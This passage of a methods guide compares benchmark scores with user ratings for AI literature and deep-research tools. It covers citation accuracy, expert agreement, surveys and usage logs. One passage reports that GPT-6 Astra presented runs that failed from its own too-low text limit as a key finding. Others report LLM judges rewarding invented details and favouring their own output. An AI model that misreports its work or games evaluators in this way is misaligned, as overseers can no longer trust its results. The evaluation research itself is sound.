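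A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one with two-thirds as many points scores 40.

To check citations, a second LLM pairs each statement with the web page it cites, then reads the page to decide whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. Du and colleagues remove the citation formatting from a report before the quality judge reads it, because long citations can distort the judge's scores. The quality score therefore cannot reflect whether the citations are right.

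### Good coverage with bad citations

Du and colleagues tested 16 systems, all of them now out of date. These five show how far apart the scores can be:

| System | Comprehensiveness | Overall quality | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.5 | 48.9 | 81% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.9 | 47.0 | 78% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 40.7 | 42.3 | 90% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 37.4 | 40.2 | 39% |
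| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search | 24.8 | 28.5 | 94% |

Twelve of the 16 systems were general LLMs with web search. Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro had the second-highest comprehensiveness score of those 12, but the lowest citation accuracy of all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest quality score and the highest citation accuracy. A high quality score is no reason to trust a system's citations, because the correlation between quality and citation accuracy across all 16 is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few systems.

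An accuracy percentage also doesn't show how many errors a reader will encounter. Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, so at 81% accuracy it also had roughly 25 unsupported ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged ten supported citations and fewer than one unsupported one. The Gemini report contains far more usable information but takes much longer to check.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split. Its LLM judge gave Gemini Deep Research 3.65 out of 4 for comprehensiveness, but the cited sources fully supported only 55% of its claims, much lower than the 81% Du and colleagues reported for a product with the same name. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues had a separate category for partial support, while Du and colleagues' judge could choose only "support" or "not support" and may have passed many claims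 that were only partly supported. The questions also differed, and Google may have changed the product between the studies. Before quoting a citation score, a team should check how the benchmark treats partial support.

### When people prefer answers with less accurate citations

An early study of AI search engines seems to show that people prefer answers with worse citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked each of four engines 1,450 questions. Thirty-four crowdworkers rated how helpful and informative the answers were, then checked the citations.

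| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Perceived usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from only four pairs of averages, one for each search engine, and the highest and lowest usefulness ratings are just 0.28 points apart. A correlation between search engине averages also doesn't show that a person choosing between two answers would pick the one with worse citations.

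The crowdworkers rated each answer's usefulness before they checked its citations, so they cannot have knowingly preferred answers with bad citations. They may also have had good reason to rate Bing Chat lowest. Liu and colleagues found that it copied most closely from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate but its answers sometimes irrelevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution, which didn't answer the question.

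The study is therefore much better evidence that people can't judge citations from the look of an answer than that they prefer inaccurate answers, which it supports only weakly. The average usefulness rating was 4.50 out of 5, although citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Some of the other sentences may have been true, since the study measured whether the cited pages supported a statement, not whether the statement was correct.

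More recent evidence comes from researchers who could open the cited sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) analysed two datasets of choices between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable choices by 102 researchers, while ResearchQA has only 169, by PhD-level annotators.

Hou and colleagues estimated how an answer's chance of winning changes when it has more of a given feature than the competing answer, adjusting for the other features. The table shows the change in percentage points for a one-standard-deviation difference.

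| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatched citations | – | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | no clear effect | +21.4 |

Citations are diverse if they are spread over many sources, so an answer that cites ten papers once each has more diverse citations than one that cites two papers five times each. A mismatched citation appears in the text but not in the reference list, or the other way round.

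People seem to like answers that draw on many sources without citing them too often. The effect on SciArena is small, since if two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more citations would win about 46.5% of the time instead of 50%. But even a small preference could work against a tool that carefully supports every claim, which citation recall rewards.

The annotators' dislike of mismatched citations suggests they penalise mistakes they can see. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their study cannot show how people react to accurate citations. The results are also correlational. For example, models that write clearly may happen to cite less.

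Four LLMs also judged the same pairs. On SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did (5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8). Three of the four favoured longer answers in both collections, while people clearly did so only in ResearchQA. The annotators penalised mismatched citations heavily, but none of the LLMs did. A benchmark that uses an LLM to choose the better of two reports may therefore reward different qualities than a person would.

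### When benchmarks miss what experts need

Hwang and colleagues compared ScholarQA-CS2's scores with the opinions of five experts recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, experts read reports from three of six systems and ranked them with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each question gave three comparisons between pairs of reports, or 600 in all, and two experts judged each one.

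The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 51.6% of comparisons. This is better than it sounds, because the experts agreed with each other on only 55.0%, and the benchmark cannot match both experts when they disagree. When both experts gave the same verdict, the benchmark matched it 62.4% of the time.

In the 55.0% figure, a comparison counts as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit for these cases would raise the experts' agreement to 82.9%. But half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%, so Hwang and colleagues probably gave these cases full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons, and most of their disagreements were about whether two reports were close enough to call a tie.

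The benchmark's rankings matched the experts' more closely for systems than for individual reports. The rank correlation was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. A correlation of 0.40 means that the benchmark and the experts put roughly 70% of the pairs of systems in the same order.

The benchmark's individual measures poorly predicted which report an expert would prefer, but this doesn't mean the measures were wrong. In a second test, four of the experts judged reports on 20 questions close to their own fields. The benchmark's score for coverage (answer recall) agreed with their overall preferences in 25% of comparisons. When Hwang and colleagues asked the experts directly whether each report covered what they expected, agreement rose to 58%. The score reflected some of what the experts meant by coverage, but coverage alone didn't determine which report they preferred.

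The experts also wanted different things. One mostly preferred relevant and complete reports, while another gave much more weight to whether the sources supported the claims, so no single overall score could match both experts' preferences.

Hwang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Use overall preferences only to compare whole systems. To validate a single measure, ask experts about that measure.
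- Report who the experts were, which systems they compared and where they disagreed.
- Match the experts to the purpose. For measures that need deep knowledge, have specialists write their own questions. For a judge meant to stand in for general users, people with a broader knowledge of the field may be better.

Agreement rates depend on which systems are compared, because experts agree more easily when reports differ a lot in quality. Du and colleagues report that their quality judge agreed with experts 71% of the time, more than the experts agreed with each other (68%). But they compared only four systems, so this doesn't show that their judge is better than the one in ScholarQA-CS2. They also report a correlation of 0.995 between the judge's scores and the experts', but this seems to be based on only four averages, and a judge with a simple prompt reached 0.989.

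Benchmarks can also miss differences that show up in real work. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gives models some of its staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing charts. It grades the output by the standard it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The score is the share of requirements that the output meets, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

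*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

In the October round, careful graders caught an error in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It had set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic grader that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a finding might have passed the work.

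The 17-point gap comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, so it isn't a general measure of how much better one model is. The previous versions of the two models had tied at 65% three weeks earlier. Epoch drops tasks that models can already do, such as making a basic chart, so the scores understate how much of Epoch's work the models could handle.

### Two tools with both kinds of score

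The best way to compare users' judgments with accuracy scores is to collect both for the same outputs. Hwang and colleagues did this with experts for Elicit and other tools. The experts tended to rank Elicit's reports lower than the benchmark scores would place them. Excluding Elicit raised the rank correlation between expert judgments and benchmark scores across systems from 0.40 to 0.70.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that their own editing may be partly to blame. They converted all the reports to one format so that experts wouldn't favour a familiar style, but this may have spoiled the way Elicit's reports were meant to look.

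Formatting is probably only part of the explanation. In a follow-up where the experts and the LLM judge checked the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision, and the judge was usually more lenient. Excluding Elicit's reports raised agreement to 75% and 81%. The experts and the judge therefore also disagreed about whether Elicit's sources supported its claims, which should depend much less on layout.

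Separate studies measured the usefulness and citation accuracy of OpenAI Deep Research. Experts in the ScholarEval study rated the tool's critiques of their research ideas 6.56 out of 10 for usefulness. Three benchmarks give fairly similar figures for its citations. Du and colleagues found that sources supported 78% of its statements, and Fan and colleagues found full support for 71% of its claims. In *ReportBench* (2025), which asks tools to write academic surveys, 79% of the tool's cited statements matched their sources.

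The benchmark results differ much more on its coverage. Fan and colleagues' judge gave it 3.57 out of 4 for comprehensiveness, but in ReportBench it found only 3.3% of the papers in the reference lists it was supposed to match. Its reports there cited about ten papers each, while the published lists seem to have averaged over 100. Even if all ten had been on the list, it would have found less than a tenth of the listed papers.

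These results are compatible, because a report can cover the main topics in a field while citing very few of its papers. A student might be happy with such a report, but a systematic reviewer couldn't use it as a literature search. The usefulness rating doesn't show which score matters more, because the experts in the ScholarEval study were asking for a critique of an idea instead.

### Separating the causes

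When users and a benchmark disagree about a tool, the team should first check whether they were judging the same task. In *AstaBench*, a simple agent running GPT-5 mini scored 74.7 on LitQA2-FullText, which asks specific questions about the contents of papers, but only 26.7 on ScholarQA-CS2, which grades reports. The same agent running GPT-4.1 scored 77.3 and 70.1. A team that looked only at LitQA2-FullText would think the two models were about equally good, and would be puzzled if users of a report-writing tool strongly preferred one of them. To rule out a difference in task, the team can apply the benchmark's scoring rule to the reports its participants received.

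The users may also differ from the people the benchmark's designers had in mind. When Hwang and colleagues gave experts questions near their fields, the benchmark agreed with the experts' preferences in 65% of 60 comparisons. When the experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, agreement fell to 57% of 75 comparisons. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are closer to general researchers than to specialists. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the second test also used different questions and replaced Elicit with another tool. A team can look for the same pattern by having a specialist and someone from a neighbouring field rate the same report.

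Some disagreements arise because users cannot see a tool's errors. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents found at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. An LLM judge that reads only the report is no more able than a user to notice the missing papers, which may help explain the high scores for comprehensiveness.

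To check how unnoticed errors affected participants' ratings of a report, the team can show them its wrong citations and the relevant papers it missed, then ask them to rate it again. If the ratings fall sharply, the participants had liked the report because they didn't know about the errors. If the ratings barely change, they may not need the accuracy that the benchmark measures. For example, someone looking for a few good papers to start with may not care that the tool missed 50 others. Participants can tell what the team expects, which will make the second ratings somewhat too low, so a small drop doesn't mean much.

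Style is harder to separate from content. Length, layout and the number of citations can all affect a rating without changing what a report says. Putting every report in the same format removes some of these differences, but the experience with Elicit suggests it can also create a new one. It is better to have some participants rate the original reports and others rate the reformatted ones. If a tool does well only in its original format, participants probably like its presentation. That is still an advantage for people who will use the tool in that format, but it isn't evidence that the content is better.

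The benchmark may also be wrong. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *DEER* that LLM judges can miss errors that only a specialist would notice, and that most citation checkers ignore claims without a citation. Their benchmark gives the judge expert-written guidance for each task and traces uncited claims back to sources cited earlier in the report. But if a report states that a new solar panel can survive a category 4 hurricane and gives no source anywhere, there is still nothing to check the claim against.

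Ignoring uncited claims matters less if they are usually true. *ReportBench* used LLMs with web access to check OpenAI Deep Research's uncited statements, and 96% were correct. Of the cited statements, 79% matched their sources, but this measures something different, because a statement can be true without matching its source.

LLM judges can also react to the wrong features of a citation. Hou and colleagues introduced errors into the reference list of one answer in each pair of ResearchQA answers. Changing the publication years or shuffling the words in the titles made all four LLMs 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web links, so that each title led to the wrong paper, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it, and the effect was significant for just two of the LLMs. Wrong links would probably be the most annoying of these faults for someone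 checking a claim, but the judges could not open the links and so had little chance of noticing.

An LLM judge may also favour reports that resemble its own writing. Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a Gemini model judged quality, and the reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research, which also had the highest quality score. It may well have deserved first place, but it led OpenAI Deep Research by only 1.9 points, so even a slight bias could have decided the order.

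Two experts can test whether the judge is at fault by checking a random sample of claims without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include claims that the judge passed as well as ones it failed, because a lenient judge's mistakes will mostly be among the passes. Suppose the judge marks 80% of a tool's claims as supported by their sources, and the experts check 50 passes and 50 failures. They reject 10 of the passes and accept 5 of the failures. The corrected figure is 0.80 × 40/50 + 0.20 × 5/50, or 66%. This 14-point error in the benchmark score could explain a disagreement with users that had seemed to be a matter of taste.

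## Deciding what the combined results support

A team that collects both usefulness ratings and accuracy scores should decide what counts as high accuracy before it sees the results. The standard should depend on how the output will be used, since a clinical guideline needs a stricter one than a quick overview.

| Result | Likely explanations | Claim the team can make | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
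| Useful and accurate | The tool does a job that participants need, or the test questions were easy | Participants found the tool useful, and a stated share of the sampled output was correct | A randomised comparison of finished work |
| Useful but inaccurate | Errors are cheap to spot, or participants did not notice them | Participants found the tool useful although a stated share of its output was wrong | Planted errors, to see how many users catch |
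| Accurate but not useful | The tool does not fit the work, or checking it takes as long as doing the task by hand | The output was accurate, but participants saw little use for it | Interviews about the obstacle, then usage logs after a fix |
| Neither | The tool does not work yet, or it failed on this kind of material | The tool did not help these participants with these questions | Accuracy on a wider set of material, before inviting more experts |

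Some results will not fit any row. Suppose the team accepts an error rate of up to 10% and measures a rate of 15%, with an interval from 4% to 26%. The true rate could be on either side of the limit, so the team should report that it doesn't know whether the tool is accurate enough. A tool with high precision and low recall can also belong in the first row for a student who wants five good papers but in the second for a systematic reviewer.

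Users can rate a tool as highly useful and still doubt its output. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 79 students who had used AI on their theses. When asked whether AI had improved the quality of their work, 78.5% gave a 6 or 7 out of 7, and 75.9% were concerned about AI's accuracy. At least 43 of the 79 must therefore have given a high rating while being concerned about accuracy.

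### When errors are cheap to spot

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reads a draft paper and lists possible errors and improvements. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with authors about to submit to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Of the 124 who answered a survey, 92.7% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% thought it was mostly or entirely factual. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third found the feedback helpful even though they didn't think it was mostly factual.

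Experts can reasonably find a tool useful even when some of its criticisms are false, because an author can often dismiss a false criticism of her proof in a few minutes, while a correct one may save the paper. One professor wrote that PAT had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm, which he fixed in time.

The time it takes to check issues still matters. To explain why they did not just run a model many times, Jayaram and colleagues imagine one that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance each time of finding a critical error. It would raise about 100 issues for every critical error it found. At three minutes each, checking them would take five hours. An author would gladly spend that long to save her main theorem, but a reviewer with six papers to assess probably would not.

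When PAT misses an error, the author has nothing to check. In a separate test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors, PAT found 26 (89.7%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 96%), and a single call to the underlying model found 16. The test did not count false alarms, which an author would also want to know about.

This score and the survey together don't justify putting PAT in the first row of the table, because the test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the STOC authors received feedback from an earlier version of PAT built on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A team can combine usefulness and accuracy results only if both come from the same version of the tool.

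### When an accurate tool goes unused

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed people who had reviewed papers for ICML, a large machine learning conference. Many of those who had not used an LLM gave reasons that would still apply if the models were more accurate. One wrote of their established way of reviewing, "It works nicely, and it's routine." An area chair, who oversees other reviewers, thought that checking an LLM's work would take about as long as doing it unaided. Among the non-users who explained their choice, 12.2% of reviewers and 30.5% of area chairs said they did not need an LLM.

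The area chair's objection is the easier one for developers to address. They could link every claim to its source passage, which would make checking faster without changing the model. The reviewer with a good routine may not need the tool, in which case the team should look for people with a different problem.

### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

Authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, must answer 15 questions on topics such as limitations, data and ethics, and justify each answer. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that used GPT-4 to compare these answers with the paper and suggest improvements. Authors submitted 234 checklists for 184 papers before the 2024 deadline.

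In the headline result, over 70% of authors found the assistant useful. In the detailed results, the figure is 70% of the 63 people who answered surveys both before and after using it, or about 44 people. If each paper had one participating author, the share among everyone who used the assistant could be from 24% to 90%, depending on what the others thought. Goldberg and colleagues found that people who skipped the second survey had started with similar expectations to those who answered it, which is mildly reassuring, but disappointed users may still have been less likely to reply.

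The evidence on errors comes from several places:

- Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracy and 14 reported excessive strictness. Some authors said the assistant had asked for information that was already in the paper.
- Every submission was told to improve between 8 and 13 of its 15 answers.
- When authors resubmitted a paper without changing an answer or its justification, the assistant's verdict on that answer changed 19% of the time. Some authors may have edited the paper itself in between.
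- When the researchers had another LLM rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained invented details, such as a description of hardware that was not in the paper, and the assistant gave them full marks.

None of these is an error rate. The 20 complaints are a count of responses, and a single response could describe several mistakes. The survey included a question about whether the feedback was accurate, but accuracy is not on the list of statements that a significant majority agreed with.

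The manipulation test is the most informative of the four because it revealed a kind of error that authors were unlikely to report. Authors notice when the assistant wrongly criticises a good answer, but have little reason to complain when it wrongly approves a bad one. Developers could therefore conclude from the complaints about strictness that the assistant should be more lenient, when it already approved confident text too easily.

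This study belongs in the top half of the table, but without an answer key we can't tell which row. A fair summary would be: "About 70% of 63 authors found the assistant useful. Many reported errors, and we did not measure how often it was wrong." The next test would be to have two experts check a random sample of the assistant's verdicts, including approvals, against the papers.

The results are also out of date as a guide to what such tools can do. Newer models have long since superseded GPT-4, and NeurIPS (2026) offered authors feedback from PAT instead.

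### A randomised comparison for performance

The ICML study shows how much a randomised comparison can add to a survey. Of the about 650 reviewers who had used an LLM and described its effects, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, 76.3% that it had saved them time and 57.2% that it had made them more confident in their evaluations.

Kim and colleagues had also run an experiment during the review process. They randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. They compared reviews of the same paper written under the two policies. Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote slightly longer reviews, but their confidence was almost identical (a difference of 0.004 on a five-point scale). Area chairs also rated the quality of the reviews almost the same under both policies (a difference of −0.007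 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.10).

This does not prove that the survey respondents were wrong, because the experiment randomised the policy and many reviewers ignored it. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. If the policy affected quality only through LLM use, we can estimate the effect of use by dividing:

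effect of using an LLM = effect of the policy / difference in the share of reviewers who used one

If LLM use differed by 69 percentage points between the two policies, the top of the interval becomes 0.10/0.69, or about 0.14 standard deviations, a small benefit. But an AI-text detector flagged 52% of reviews under the ban and 65% under the permissive policy. If the real difference in use was only 13 points, the top of the interval would be about 0.75, a large benefit. The experiment is good evidence that this policy made little difference to ratings, but much weaker evidence about how much LLMs help a reviewer.

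The quality ratings are also opinions. In a second comparison, which randomised papers instead of reviewers, rated quality was 0.08 points higher under the permissive policy. The difference fell to 0.04 after adjusting for review length, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews. The experiment did not measure time, so it cannot show whether the reported time savings were real.

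A team testing a literature tool can avoid most of these problems by randomising access to the tool for each research question, recording whether participants used it, and scoring the finished work against an answer key. METR randomised access in this way for programming tasks.

### Usage logs for adoption

Logs record how people use a tool when no researcher is observing them. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released the Asta Interaction Dataset, which covers two tools from the Allen Institute for AI. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers, and ScholarQA writes a report with citations. The dataset contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks from February to August 2025.

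The logs record behavior that a one-hour session would miss. They show that 50.5% of ScholarQA users and 42.1% of PaperFinder users returned to an earlier result, typically several hours later. Readers skipped the introduction of a ScholarQA report 43% of the time. Developers can use these findings to decide what to save and what to put first in a report.

Even simple counts need care, though. Haddad and colleagues report in one place that about 40% of users made at least two queries and fewer than 10% made ten or more. Elsewhere, they report that repeat users outnumbered single-query users two to one, and that more than half of the repeat users made over 15 queries. These figures cannot all be true of the same group of users, so it is unclear how many people adopted the tools.

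Click data can also be hard to interpret. Between their first and fourth queries, ScholarQA users became 27% more likely to open the evidence behind a citation, which suggests they were learning to check. PaperFinder users became 24% less likely to click through to a paper. Haddad and colleagues think this is because the result list already gave them enough context, but the same drop would appear if people had started to trust the summaries without checking them.

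Repeated use is weak evidence that the answers are correct. Only 10% of first-time users who ran into an outright failure came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked. Answer quality made much less difference, with 62.3% of users returning after a ScholarQA report that an LLM rated as high quality and 54.7% after one it rated as low quality. We would expect this pattern if users notice failures but often miss bad answers, although the LLM's ratings don't measure correctness and the two comparisons cover different groups.

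*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that interviewees who felt AI let them do more kept using it even after they discovered consequential mistakes. One participant explained, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

### Repeated surveys for novelty

A repeated survey can show whether people still like a tool after the novelty has worn off. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large German research organisation that was trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The first wave, in November and December 2024, had 66 scientists and 40 administrators, and the second, in March and April 2025, had 51 and 39. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −3 to +3.

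| | Scientists, 2024 | Scientists, 2025 | Administrators, 2024 | Administrators, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.35 |
| Ease of use | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Output quality | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Technical reliability | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

Scientists' ratings of Copilot rose significantly for usefulness (p = 0.022) and ease of use (p = 0.016). No change among administrators was significant. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that scientists in particular learned to fit Copilot into their work.

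The evidence for a difference between scientists and administrators is weak. Usefulness rose by 0.67 points among scientists and 0.41 among administrators. The gap of 0.26 has a standard error of nearly 0.4, calculated from the published p-values, so it could easily be due to chance.

The rise among scientists may not be due to learning either. Few people answered both surveys, so the second may have attracted more enthusiasts. Microsoft also updated Copilot eight times during the study, and the later version may have been better. The study provides little evidence about the effect of novelty, because staff received their licences in May 2024 and had six months to get used to Copilot before the first of these two surveys.

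A team can measure the effect of novelty by surveying the same people in their first week and again after two or three months, keeping the tool's version fixed if possible, and asking those who stopped using it why they did. The NeurIPS study compared the same 63 people before and after they used the assistant. The share who viewed its usefulness positively fell by about 20 percentage points, although this reflects disappointed expectations more than fading novelty.

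### Wording the conclusions

Overstated conclusions often start from a sound result and drop the words that limit it.

| Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|
| Experts confirmed the tool's accuracy. | Twelve experts judged the output accurate; we made no independent check. |
| The tool found significant theory gaps in more than a third of papers. | Of the survey respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found gaps that took over an hour to fix. |
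| Scientists found Copilot more useful as they learned to use it. | Scientists surveyed in spring 2025 rated Copilot 0.67 points more useful than a mostly different group had in late 2024. |

Liu and colleagues wrote that HumanStudyProgram's users "generally perceived the extraction as accurate". Leaving out "perceived" would turn this report of users' opinions into a claim that the extraction was accurate.

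The second example comes from PAT's trial at ICML. The blog post *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) gives the 35.4% as a share of authors whose papers contained theory. The later paper on PAT applies the same percentage to ICML respondents in general, which makes the result sound broader.

The two accounts also differ on how many authors were satisfied. The blog post reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents, or about 637 people, found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The paper reports 90.7% of 733, or about 665. Dropping some respondents would not explain the difference, because a subset cannot contain more satisfied people than the full group. The team may have collected more answers or grouped them differently, but readers cannot tell. A percentage should always come with the number of people, the exact question and the answers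 counted as positive.

### A reporting checklist

A short study can fit all of this on one page:

- Participants: how many people the team invited, how many took part and finished, what they know about the subject, and how much they already use AI.
- Materials: whether participants brought their own, and whether the model could have seen the answers in training.
- Preparation: the exact version of the tool, which output the team generated in advance, how many runs failed, and what help the moderator gave.
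- Comparison: which other tool or method participants used, in what order, and whether they knew which was new.
- Answer key: who wrote it, whether they finished before seeing the output, and how often the scorers agreed. If there was no key, the abstract should mention it.
- Intervals: the uncertainty in each accuracy figure, allowing for errors that cluster within a report, and every individual rating if the group is small.
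- Negative comments: how many participants made each criticism, in the main text and next to the praise.
- Developer involvement: which of the people who recruited participants, ran sessions, scored output and analysed the results had also built the tool or worked for the company that sells it.
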